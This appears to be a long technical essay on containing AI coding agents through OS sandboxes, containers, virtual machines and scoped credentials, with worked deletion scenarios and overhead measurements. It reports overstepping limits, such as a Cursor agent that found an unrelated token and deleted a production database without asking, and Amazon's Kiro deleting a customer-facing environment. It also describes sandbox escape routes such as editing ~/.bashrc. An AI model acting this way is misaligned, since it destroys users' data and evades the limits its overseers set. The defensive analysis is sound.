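Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. `rm`, for example, deletes a file with a call named `unlinkat`. The filter can check which call a process is making and the call's numeric arguments, but a path is passed as a memory address, and the filter can't read what is stored there. Seccomp can therefore forbid deletion everywhere, but it can't allow deletion in `build` while forbidding it in `Photos`. Harnesses mostly use seccomp to block other kinds of call, such as those that open network connections.

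On macOS, Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. The harness passes a profile, which is a list of rules, to a program called `sandbox-exec`. A minimal one might be:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/app"))
(deny network*)
```

Seatbelt can also match path patterns while a command runs. OpenAI says that on Linux, Codex may have to search for files that match a pattern such as `**/*.env` before the sandbox starts.

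| Mechanism | Can express | Can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | one folder writable, another read-only, a third hidden; no network | editing without deleting; new folders during a command |
| Landlock | separate rights to read, write, create and remove; which TCP ports a process may use | loosening a rule later; limits by website name |
| Seccomp | a ban on a particular system call | any rule that depends on a path |
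| Seatbelt | allow and deny rules for paths and patterns | a looser profile after the program has started |

These mechanisms have no information about what the user asked for, so a mistaken deletion succeeds wherever the rules permit deletion. They do stop an ordinary account from gaining new privileges, so `sudo` doesn't work inside these Linux sandboxes, even if the user has turned off its password prompt.

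### One mistaken deletion, five settings

Suppose Ana keeps a project in `~/app` and her photos in `~/Photos`. Her agent is working in the project on Linux and means to delete the `build` folder, but it runs `rm -rf build/ ~/`, which also targets her home directory.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes for Codex. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Ana loses nothing if she refuses or has set Codex never to ask for approval. If she approves the command, it runs outside the sandbox's boundary and deletes her home directory.

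The default for local work is workspace-write, which lets commands change files in the workspace. `rm` deletes `build` and then starts on the home directory. Each attempt to delete a photograph fails because `~/Photos` is on a read-only mount. But `~/app` is also in the home directory and is writable, so `rm` deletes everything in it except protected folders such as `.git`. Ana can restore everything she has committed, but not that morning's edits.

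The third mode, danger-full-access, removes the sandbox. With no sandbox, the command deletes everything Ana owns in her home directory, including the Git history. Only ordinary file permissions remain, and they protect the system's files.

Claude Code's sandbox sets similar limits. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands can write only in the working directory and its subfolders by default, but can read almost the whole computer. When the harness approves sandboxed commands automatically, it still prompts for approval before an `rm` that targets the home directory. If Ana approves, the command still runs in the sandbox, which stops it from deleting her photographs. If the same deletion is inside a Python script, the harness may not prompt her, but the kernel applies the same limits.

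The table shows what survives if the command runs without Ana approving an exception to the sandbox.

| Setting | `~/Photos` | Files in `~/app` | `~/app/.git` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, read-only | survives | survive | survives |
| Codex, workspace-write | survives | lost | survives |
| Codex, danger-full-access | lost | lost | lost |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | survives | lost | probably lost |
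| Claude Code, sandbox off | lost | lost | lost |

The entry for `.git` under Claude Code is uncertain because Anthropic's page describes the working directory as writable and mentions no exception for the Git history.

These results depend on where Ana starts the agent. If she starts it in her home directory, that directory becomes the workspace, and the agent can change or delete the photographs. To reduce this risk, OpenAI's Codex recommends read-only mode for any folder without version control, which includes most home directories. Codex's workspace also includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`, so a careless clean-up there can still delete other programs' files.

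Workspace-write mode would have prevented most of the damage in the July 2026 deletions that OpenAI explained, because most of those users had turned on full access. It would have given much less protection to a user whose only copy of their data was in the project.

### Why file limits need network limits

A sandbox that restricts only writing still lets the agent read private files. Suppose a program can't log in to a server, and the agent posts the error message to a public help site along with the program's settings file, which contains a password. Restricting writes wouldn't prevent this, because the agent changes nothing on the disk, but blocking the connection to the site would.

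A sandbox that blocks network access but lets the agent write anywhere also has a gap. Suppose the agent adds a line to `~/.bashrc`, the file of commands that runs when Ana opens a terminal, to upload her project folder as a backup. The line can't upload anything from inside the sandbox, but the next time Ana opens a terminal, it runs outside the sandbox with her full network access.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) makes the same argument about agents under an attacker's control. Without a network limit, such an agent could send out login keys, and without a file limit, it could escape the sandbox and reach the network. Claude Code therefore sends sandboxed traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections only to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so if Ana approves `github.com` to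 let the agent download a library, the agent can also upload files there.

Codex turns off network access for local commands by default, which is safer but often inconvenient. Teaching slides from UT Austin note that installs fail without network access, and the configuration they give students turns it on. The cloud version of Codex avoids part of the problem with a setup phase that can download what the project needs before the agent starts working offline.

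### Fewer prompts, and the cost in speed

A harness can show fewer permission prompts when the sandbox already limits the damage a command can do. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use, equivalent to going from 50 prompts to eight. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured this, and its developers may use the agent for different work than its customers do. The figure also doesn't show whether accidents became less common. Still, a large reduction is plausible, because a harness can run most tests and searches without asking if they can't change anything outside the project. Fewer prompts might also keep users more alert, since Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often as the number of prompts grew.

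*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux agent sandbox that doesn't need root and shows that such confinement can add little overhead. Sandlock gives every rule it can settle in advance, such as which folders are writable, to Landlock or seccomp, and the kernel then enforces these rules by itself. Other decisions depend on what the program does as it runs, such as which server it contacts. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process that can allow or refuse the call.

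This allows limits that change during a task. Installing a project's libraries requires network access, but running its tests may not. Sandlock's supervisor can detect that the test program is starting and withdraw network access from then on. Wang and Zheng warn that hostile code could avoid detection because the supervisor recognises the program by its name or arguments. This matters less for an agent that is merely careless.

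While a call is paused, another part of the program could change the server's address in memory after the supervisor has checked it. Sandlock deals with this by copying the address, checking the copy and using it to make the connection itself. It leaves limits on file paths to Landlock, which doesn't have this weakness.

Wang and Zheng measured the cost on an ordinary Linux computer.

| | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
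|---|---|---|---|
| Starting and running `echo` | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 260 ms |
| Database writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 57,000 |
| Short network exchange, with the supervisor checking each message | 0.020 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.019 ms |

Sandlock would add about one second a day for an agent that runs 200 commands daily. Starting a new Docker container for each command would add nearly a minute, but many agents keep one container running and so start it only once. The database test used Redis, which keeps its data in memory, so it is weak evidence of how a build that opens thousands of files would perform. The extra network delay is trivial compared with a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

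Sandlock passed all ten of its developers' checks, which included blocking attempts to read a file outside the permitted folders and to connect to a server that wasn't on the allowed list. Common tools such as `make`, `node` and `pytest` ran once they had access to their temporary folders. These tests were small and run by the people who built Sandlock, who leave a wider study of compatibility to future work. Sandlock can also hold back file changes until someone accepts them.

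### When the sandbox doesn't fit the work

Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 41 involve a sandbox that didn't fit the task. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, including test suites, project builds and access to the graphics processor. Others let the agent delete project files or leak login details that the user had shared with the sandbox.

Software development tools often need to write outside the project folder. A package manager may keep downloaded libraries in the home directory, and a deployment tool may update its settings there. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside it. For tools that need only one or two folders, Anthropic recommends making those folders writable instead of exempting the tool from the sandbox.

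Every extra writable folder is another place where a mistaken deletion can succeed. An example in OpenAI's account of its own Codex setup makes all of `~/development` writable. Someone who works on several projects then sees far fewer prompts, but if Ana did the same, `rm -rf ~/` would empty all her projects there instead of one.

The other common answer is to run the command again without the sandbox. In Claude Code, the model can request this after the sandbox causes a failure, and the request goes through the normal permission process. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests push users to disable the sandbox entirely. In Ana's case, `rm` would print an error for every photograph it couldn't delete. If the agent treated those errors as an obstacle and asked to try again outside the sandbox, one careless approval would let `rm` delete those photographs.

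A sandbox may also fail to start. Ubuntu 24.04 and later normally block a feature that Bubblewrap needs. By default, Claude Code then shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. These settings turn the sandbox on, treat a failed start as an error and stop the model from requesting an exception:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
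  }
}
```

Sandlock is stricter by default. It refuses to run on a kernel that lacks the Landlock features it requires, which arrived in Linux 6.12.

Codex can also have trouble starting its sandbox, especially inside a Docker container. In that case, OpenAI advises relying on the container for isolation and using full-access mode inside it. To test the sandbox on Linux, a user can run `codex sandbox linux touch ~/sandbox-test`, which tries to create an empty file in the home directory. With the default limits, the command should fail if the project is in a subfolder of the home directory.

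Even a working sandbox may not cover everything the agent does. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files rely on the harness's permission rules instead.

### Which harnesses turn it on

Two source-code surveys published in 2026 found that most coding agents don't use the operating system's sandbox by default. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined 13 open-source agents in April and found that only Codex used the system's sandbox. Five others ran commands in Docker containers. Barbaste and colleagues examined 11 harnesses, mostly July versions, and found native sandboxes in Codex and Gemini CLI and an optional one in Claude Code. The table combines these results with those of Zhong and colleagues, who also looked at Cursor and Copilot.

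| Harness | Sandbox for shell commands | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | operating system's own | yes, with an offer to rerun outside it |
| Cursor | operating system's own | yes, with an offer to rerun outside it |
| Claude Code | operating system's own | no |
| VS Code Copilot | operating system's own | no |
| Gemini CLI | operating system's own or Docker | no |
| Aider, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi | none | no |

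Rombaut lists no sandbox for Gemini CLI, Barbaste and colleagues list a native one for three operating systems, and Zhong and colleagues list Docker as an option. These findings may differ because the product changed between the studies or because Rombaut recorded only the default behavior.

Building a sandbox for several operating systems takes thousands of lines of code, but there are other reasons to leave it out. Hermes, one of the largest harnesses in the July survey, has no operating-system sandbox of its own, though it can run commands in a separate environment such as a container. The developers of Pi, a deliberately small harness, argue that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". A Claude Code user who misses the warning may indeed believe that a sandbox is running when it isn't. But even an incomplete sandbox would have kept most of the home directories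 in these accidents intact, so clearer warnings seem better than no sandbox.

### When the harness already runs as root

A sandbox can still restrict the agent when the harness runs as root, because read-only mounts and Landlock rules apply to root, while file permissions don't. But if the sandbox fails to start, or the user approves a command outside it, running as root exposes the whole machine, whereas under an ordinary account file permissions would still protect `/etc`, `/boot` and other people's files. Claude Code's built-in file tools, which run outside the sandbox, would also have root's rights.

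A root process outside the sandbox can damage the sandbox. Suppose an agent gets approval to remove unused packages, and Bubblewrap is among them. In the next session, Claude Code can't start its sandbox, so with the default settings it shows a warning and runs every command as root outside the sandbox. Root may also keep privileges inside the sandbox that an ordinary account wouldn't have, depending on how the harness sets it up.

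All these sandboxes share the kernel with the rest of the machine, so a serious flaw in it could let a hostile program escape. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to resist kernel flaws or attackers with root-like privileges, and they recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code on shared servers.

The sandbox also blocks much of what people want root for. Installing a system package with `apt` requires writing to `/usr` and `/var`, which Codex's default sandbox makes read-only even for root. The user can make those folders writable or let `apt` run outside the sandbox, but either way a mistake in the `apt` command can damage the system.

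## How far does a virtual machine confine an agent that is root inside it?

An agent in a virtual machine can install packages as root without touching the host's `/usr`, because the guest has its own. A mistaken command can ruin the guest completely, but it can damage the host's files only where somebody has connected the two machines. People usually connect them because the agent needs a project to work on.

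### Why root in the guest has no power over the host

Root bypasses permission checks only in the kernel it runs under. In a VM this is the guest's kernel, which can use only the memory, processor time and virtual devices that the hypervisor provides. If Ana keeps her photos on the host and shares nothing with the guest, no path in the guest leads to them, so a command given the wrong path can't damage them.

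The processor enforces this boundary under the hypervisor's control, as Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* explains. The guest's kernel decides how programs use the guest's memory, but a second set of tables translates each guest address into an address in the host's physical memory, and only the hypervisor can change those tables. Even if root rewrites the whole guest kernel, it cannot reach memory that those tables don't map.

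The guest's disk is usually a file on the host. AWS's introduction to Firecracker, its program for running small, fast VMs called microVMs, starts one from two downloaded files, a Linux kernel and an image of a complete filesystem. In The First Derivative's *The Machine Inside The Machine*, a user examined Claude Cowork's VM and also found a set of files, including a small one for the boot settings. When the guest deletes something, its kernel changes some blocks on the virtual disk, and the hypervisor writes those blocks into the image file. The host's kernel handles this as an ordinary write to one file.

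### What a deletion by guest root destroys

Suppose Ana's VM has no shared folders and its disk is `agent.img`, a 40 GB file on her laptop. The agent makes the Mythic Society mistake as root and runs `rm -rf ""/*`. The guest's kernel lets `rm` delete nearly everything under `/`. The main exceptions are `/proc` and `/sys`, whose contents the kernel generates itself.

Programs already running may continue for a while, but the agent's next `ls` fails because the `ls` program no longer exists, and the guest won't boot again.

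On the host, `agent.img` still has the same name and nominal size. Ana's photos, the host's system and any other VMs are intact. With Firecracker, the guest's kernel also survives, because it is a separate file on the host. Ana loses whatever existed only in the guest, such as a test database and code the agent hadn't handed over. If the harness ran there, she also loses the agent's memory and its edits to its own code.

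She may be able to recover some of this by switching the VM off, so that nothing more is written to `agent.img`, and running a recovery program on a copy of the file. This won't work if the hypervisor passed the guest's TRIM commands to the host, because the host will have freed the trimmed parts of the file.

### Root in containers, gVisor and VMs

Root in an ordinary container is still user ID 0 to the host's kernel. Docker removes many of its capabilities and gives the container its own set of files, so `rm -rf /*` deletes the container's files but not the host's, except in folders mounted from the host. In those folders, the container's root can normally delete files that belong to any account, including some that Ana couldn't delete herself. Docker's privileged mode restores the missing capabilities and gives the container access to the host's devices, including its disks.

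A user namespace reduces this power by translating user IDs. On Linux, the file `/etc/subuid` might contain the line `ana:100000:65536`, which reserves 65,536 IDs for Ana's containers, starting at 100000. If the container's user 0 is user 100000 on the host, that user can install packages in the container but owns nothing outside it. In a mounted folder that belongs to Ana, the kernel applies the permissions for "other" users, which usually don't allow writing.

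That also stops the agent from working on the project. Podman, a container program that can run without root, normally avoids this problem by mapping the container's root to the account that started it. If Ana started the container, the agent can do anything to a mounted folder that she can.

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, falls between containers and VMs. One of its programs, the Sentry, acts as a kernel for the container and handles its system calls, while another, the Gofer, passes file operations to the host. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates its isolation below that of a full VM, because it still relies on the host's operating system. It also runs fewer programs than Docker, since the Sentry doesn't support every system call. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes gVisor as the sandbox for code that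 Claude runs on the company's servers for claude.ai.

| Where the agent is root | What handles its system calls | What `rm -rf /*` destroys | Files in a folder shared for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | host's kernel | the whole system and every user's files | lost |
| Ordinary container | host's kernel, with fewer capabilities | the container's files | lost, whoever owns them |
| Container with user namespaces | host's kernel, as an unprivileged account | the container's files | lost if that account can delete them |
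| gVisor | the Sentry, which relies on the host's kernel | the container's files | lost if the Gofer can delete them |
| VM or microVM | guest's own kernel | the guest's files | lost if the host's sharing program can delete them |

A container protects unshared files from accidental deletion about as well as a VM does. A VM is better for system administration, because the agent can install a new kernel, load drivers and reboot. An ordinary container has no kernel of its own, so an agent couldn't have attempted Shlegeris's upgrade in one. If the upgrade had failed in a VM, he would have lost only the guest.

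*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a home-built setup in which the agent normally runs in a VM, but uses a container with user namespaces when it needs the graphics processor, which is awkward to give to a VM. Winninger considers the container the weaker boundary because container software has a history of security flaws.

### What the isolation costs

Containers run at close to the host's speed. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) reviews early research that found most of their overhead in disk-heavy work. VMs used to be much slower to start than containers. AWS (2020) presented Firecracker as addressing both the overhead of QEMU, a conventional VM program, and the weaker isolation of containers.

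| | Cost |
|---|---|
| gVisor, network | 2–5 ms more to open a connection |
| gVisor, disk | about 20–40% more overhead on sequential reads |
| Firecracker, start-up | under 125 ms |
| Firecracker, 50 VMs starting at once | 99% start within about 146 ms |
| Memory overhead per VM | Firecracker 3 MB, Cloud Hypervisor 13 MB, QEMU 131 MB |
| Firecracker, network speed | about 15 Gbit/s, compared with 44 on the host |

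The gVisor figures come from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare. Those agents spent most of their time waiting for a model to respond, which took 0.5 to 3 seconds each time, so the slower disk hardly mattered. It would matter more in a large build that reads thousands of files. Wang and Zheng also warn that some build tools have compatibility problems under gVisor.

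The 125 ms figure is the Firecracker project's own, quoted in Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*. The other Firecracker measurements and the memory comparison come from Lin's notes on the project's 2020 research paper, so current versions may differ. QEMU's extra 131 MB per VM is trivial on Ana's laptop, which runs one VM, but on a server running 1,000 agents it would add up to 131 GB, compared with 3 GB for Firecracker.

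The start-up time covers only the period until the guest's first program runs, and preparing a useful environment takes longer. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that gives each agent job its own Firecracker VM. The system's main automated test took 28.5 seconds, including downloading a system image, starting the VM and running the checks. An agent that keeps one VM for a whole session waits for this setup only once.

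Running a microVM inside a rented cloud VM adds another layer of virtualization. In Oracle's tests, running Firecracker directly on a physical server instead was about 3% faster for computation, 8–11% faster for moving data in memory and 16% faster for writing files in sequence. Oracle calls these illustrative results from a single environment, but they suggest that the slowdown is acceptable for most coding work.

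### How file damage leaves the guest

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) points out that the usual advice, to keep nothing of value in the VM, is hard to follow because a useful VM has to exchange files with the host and almost always needs some network access.

Shared folders are the most direct way for an agent to damage files on the host. When the agent deletes a file in one, the guest sends a request to a program on the host, and that program deletes the real file. A VM can therefore fail to prevent an accident like Nick Davidov's. Anthropic's first version of Cowork ran in a full VM, but a VM can't protect family photographs in a folder the user has shared with it. The Mythic Society's deletion likewise reached Windows drives because they were mounted in the Linux system where the agent ran.

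Sandbox developers have a good reason to share folders automatically. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that only 26 currently used a sandbox. The survey was informal and a third of the respondents worked in security, so sandboxes may be even rarer among ordinary users. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, seven complained that sharing files was hard or slow. SideKernel, a microVM for Macs, therefore mounts the current folder with write access as soon as it starts. Prasakis acknowledges that the agent can destroy anything in that folder.

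If the shared folder is in Dropbox or iCloud Drive, the host's synchronisation program repeats the deletion on Ana's other computers. The same happens without a shared folder if the synchronisation program runs in the guest.

An agent with root in the guest can also damage devices attached to the VM. If Ana attaches a USB drive, the agent can format it. Attaching a disk partition that the host is also using can corrupt it even if the agent makes no mistake, because two kernels are changing one filesystem without coordinating. The guest's own disk can fill the host's disk if its image file grows as the guest writes to it. On a laptop with 200 GB free, an agent that keeps writing to a 500 GB virtual disk will use up the free space and leave the host unable to save anything.

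Servers that share files over a network often give root on another machine only the rights of an anonymous account, but a common setup still accepts the user ID numbers that other machines send. Many Linux systems give their first ordinary account the number 1000. If Ana has that number on the server, the agent can switch to account 1000 in the guest and delete her files on the server.

A firewall on the host can close this route. Winninger's host blocks the agent from private network addresses, where home and office file servers normally are. Tracekit Box refuses connections to these addresses even if the user has added the server's name to the list of permitted sites. Cloud VMs need similar care. Fly.io's machines, for example, can reach an organisation's private network, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Agent with root shell*.

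### One project folder, shared in two ways

Suppose Ana gives the guest write access to `~/app`, which appears there as `/mnt/app`. The agent again runs `rm -rf ""/*` as root. This deletes the guest's files and the project, including `.git`, because a plain shared folder doesn't protect the Git history the way Codex's sandbox does. Ana's photos survive because they are outside the shared folder. The only remaining copies of the project are those she has pushed to a server or backed up.

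Winninger's arrangement prevents this. The host shares the project read-only, and the agent works on a clone. In this simplified version, the clone is in a second, writable shared folder that contains only the agent's work. That folder is `/work` in the guest and `/srv/agent` on the host.

```
# in the guest
git clone /mnt/app /work/app

# on the host, when Ana wants the results
cd ~/app
git fetch /srv/agent/app '+refs/heads/*:refs/remotes/agent/*'
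git diff --name-status main agent/main
git merge --ff-only agent/main
```

The `fetch` command copies the agent's commits into Ana's repository without changing her own branches or files. It doesn't copy Git hooks, so a faulty hook in the clone stays there. The `diff` command lists the changed files and marks each deleted one with a D. The last command accepts the changes, but only if Ana's branch has no new commits of its own.

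If the agent now deletes everything, each attempt on `/mnt/app` fails with the message "Read-only file system".

| | `~/Photos` | `~/app`, including `.git` | Agent's work since the last fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project shared for writing | survives | lost | lost |
| Project read-only, agent works on a clone | survives | survives | lost |

If Ana fetched at noon and the deletion happens at three, she loses three hours of the agent's work and none of her own. But she has to collect and check the results. A mistaken deletion the agent has committed will still reach her project if she merges without reading the list.

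Tracekit Box builds this check into the system. It creates the agent's workspace from a copy of the project, without the Git history or files that normally hold passwords. When the job ends, it saves the changes as a patch, a list of edits to each file. A separate program on the host approves or rejects the changes to every file before Tracekit Box writes any of them, and changes to files that control automated builds need explicit permission. Tracekit Box also stops if a file on the host has changed in the meantime, so it won't overwrite Ana's newer edits. The system passed all 13 of its developer's end-to-end checks, but it is a first version, and it can only catch a bad deletion that its rules cover.

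The read-only setting must be made on the host, as with an evaluator's files, because root in the guest can undo a guest setting with a single command. An agent trying to get a build working might run that command just because the build failed with a read-only filesystem error.

### Where Claude Cowork puts its controls

Many of Cowork's users can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. In the original design, the whole agent ran as an ordinary user in a Linux VM. The VM could access only two folders on the host's disk, the one the user had selected and a settings folder.

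Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for this VM. Two are outside the guest's kernel and would still work if the agent became root in the guest. The other four depend on the guest, and Anthropic keeps them minimal because the outer two provide most of the isolation.

The location of these controls matters more than their number because root in the guest can disable all the controls there. Suppose each of four controls in the guest fails one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. But an agent with root might switch off the firewall, change the mount options and stop the monitoring program during a single repair. None of these changes would affect a control on the host. Winninger follows the same reasoning, turning off the VM's firewall and doing all the filtering on the host.

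Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the VM because Cowork became unusable whenever the VM failed to start. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, shell commands and code still run in the VM, but the agent's built-in tools read and write the user's connected folders directly on the host and keep working if the VM fails.

This helps with an agent that might damage itself, because guest root can't edit a harness that runs on the host, and the agent can still report the problem after wrecking the guest. But the VM no longer confines the file tools, which rely on the application's own permission checks. If a connected folder contains a link to `~/Photos`, the application must work out where the link leads before it allows or denies access. The developer who lost his stock-options data to junctions had a similar problem.

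Cowork can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The last option is a sensible default for family photographs, but it doesn't stop an agent from replacing a file's contents, which is a more common accident than deletion in Zhong and colleagues' reports.

The VM also hides the agent's activity from security software on the host. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

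### Accidents, attacks and upkeep

Tests in 2026 showed that AI agents with strong hacking skills can break out of conventional virtual machines, according to Trail of Bits. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a VM to contain a hostile agent, but VMs remain just as useful against accidents. A mistaken `rm` is an ordinary request to the guest's kernel and can affect only the files that kernel can reach, so it can't delete files on the host that aren't shared with the VM, however capable the model is.

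Still, the owner can't always know which problem they will have, and reducing the risk of attack takes little effort. The guest's isolation depends on the host and its VM software, so both need prompt security updates, and updating the guest doesn't patch them.

The VM should also have as few virtual devices as possible. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the tests' conclusion that even a display gives an attacker more to exploit. A coding agent can usually manage with a disk, a text console and a network connection. Tracekit Box removes even the network card and sends all traffic through a program on the host. Having fewer devices also helps prevent accidents, such as the agent formatting an attached USB drive.

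Keeping valuable data out of the VM requires checking what it can reach, as well as what is on its disk. On a Linux guest, this command lists common types of shared folder and network share:

```
findmnt -t virtiofs,9p,vboxsf,nfs,nfs4,cifs
```

Ana should run it before she starts the agent. If she would mind losing the contents of any folder listed as writable, she can share that folder read-only from the host, disconnect it or give the agent a copy.

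Short-lived machines prevent small mistakes from accumulating. After a month of installing packages and editing system files, an agent may leave a guest that nobody understands, whereas a new VM starts from a known state. SideKernel creates a new microVM for each session, but its `save` command carries installed packages and settings over to later sessions. If the agent breaks the package manager and Ana saves without noticing, it will be broken at the start of every later session.

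Short-lived machines are less convenient for a self-modifying agent, because deleting the VM also deletes the agent's improvements to itself. The supervisor on the host can copy out the versions that pass its tests and install the latest one in each new guest. This preserves the agent's useful edits without the accumulated unrelated changes to the system.

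## What can the agent still destroy through its credentials?

A virtual machine with no shared folders protects the files on Ana's laptop, but not a database her company rents from a cloud provider. If the agent has a credential for that provider, such as a password, key or access token, it can delete the database from inside the VM as easily as from the laptop.

### Why a token works from anywhere

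The kernel checks permissions when a program deletes a local file, but it only sends the request when the program deletes something held by a cloud provider. The provider's server authorizes or rejects that request, usually by checking a token, a long string of characters tied to an account and a set of permissions. The server can't check which user ID on the local machine sent the request. Many services use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

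Root makes little difference to what an agent can destroy through its credentials. Even with root, the agent needs a credential to delete a database outside the VM, and with that credential it can delete the database from the most restricted account. Root matters mainly because it lets the agent read every token stored on the machine.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Crane, gave the fullest account of its accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. PocketOS rented its servers from Railway, a cloud provider.

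1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided, without asking, to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a service's data.
2. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domain names.
3. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the provider instructions. The request contained the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID.
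4. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers used.
5. Railway's backups of the volume disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old, and the next morning people arrived to collect cars when the rental companies had no record of their bookings. He spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations.

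When Crane asked the model to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. That is plausible, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show whether it belonged to staging or production.

### Cursor, Railway and Crane

Crane complains that Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands in production failed, along with his own project's safety rules. The rule the model quoted back to him forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. It doesn't mention cloud services, though a careful reader would apply it to them too. Crane concludes that the limits have to be built into the API and the token system, because the model may not follow a prompt.

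He considers Railway's failures worse. Its API deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation, a token made for domain names could delete data, and the backups were stored in the same volume they were meant to protect. Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly schedules, but backing up more often wouldn't have helped if one API call deleted every copy.

Abdelwahab disputes some of this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that Railway already offered narrower tokens than Crane's, which had access to Crane's whole account, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. He also writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site.

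Railway did recover the data. Crane announced this on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. But for more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) shows that, before PocketOS lost its data, a Railway employee had already answered another customer who asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. The employee said that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services.

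Many readers blamed Crane. He admitted to a critic quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* that the company shouldn't have had a production key on its computer. But when others said he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. If an agent runs under the user's account, it can open any file the user can, so leaving a key in one of those files does give the agent access to it.

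Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, blames "vibe coding", the habit of accepting an AI's work without reviewing it. Crane's account doesn't establish that he worked this way, and reviewing the agent's code wouldn't have stopped a command the agent ran while working. Crane was responsible for leaving the token where the agent could read it, and Railway for an API that allowed a single request with that token to delete a company's database.

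### Inherited permissions at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer and did not need the second approval that such changes normally require.

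Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error. It said a role, which is a named set of permissions, had been misconfigured, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

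The two sides disagree more about what to call the failure than about how it happened. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and an agent that inherits a role also gets its excess permissions. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that is a poor reason to give an agent every permission its operator has. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, though The Stack notes that it didn't say who counts as a peer.

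### Separate accounts and narrower tokens

Security vendors quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* recommend giving each agent its own account, with only the permissions it needs and its own activity log. They sell products for this, but the advice is sound. It can mean two things:

- A separate account on the computer would have stopped the agent from finding Crane's token, provided that the account couldn't read the file.
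- A separate account at Railway, with access only to staging, would have been safer for the task itself. It wouldn't have blocked a token the agent found elsewhere, because Railway would have treated the request as Crane's.

The cost is another set of logins to maintain, and the agent will sometimes lack a permission that the task needs.

The next improvement is to limit each token by action and by resource (the projects or environments it covers). The table applies this to Crane's original purpose, managing domain names, and assumes the domains belonged to the production site. The first four rows are token types Abdelwahab describes, and the table assumes each allows every action on the resources it covers. The last row is the kind Crane wants.

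| Token | Can manage production domains | Can delete the production volume |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account | yes | yes |
| One workspace (a team's projects) | yes | yes |
| One project, production environment | yes | yes |
| One project, staging environment | no | no |
| Domain changes only | yes | no |

If those assumptions are right, Abdelwahab's answer is incomplete. A narrower token would have protected Crane's other projects, but any token that could manage production domains could also have deleted the production volume. Railway would have refused the request only if the token's permissions had been limited to specific actions. Such limits take time to set up because somebody has to work out which actions a job needs, and the first attempt often leaves one out.

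Separate rights to write and to delete are a useful form of this. Suppose Ana's agent has to add test bookings to a PostgreSQL database. She can create a database account for it and grant two rights:

```
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN;
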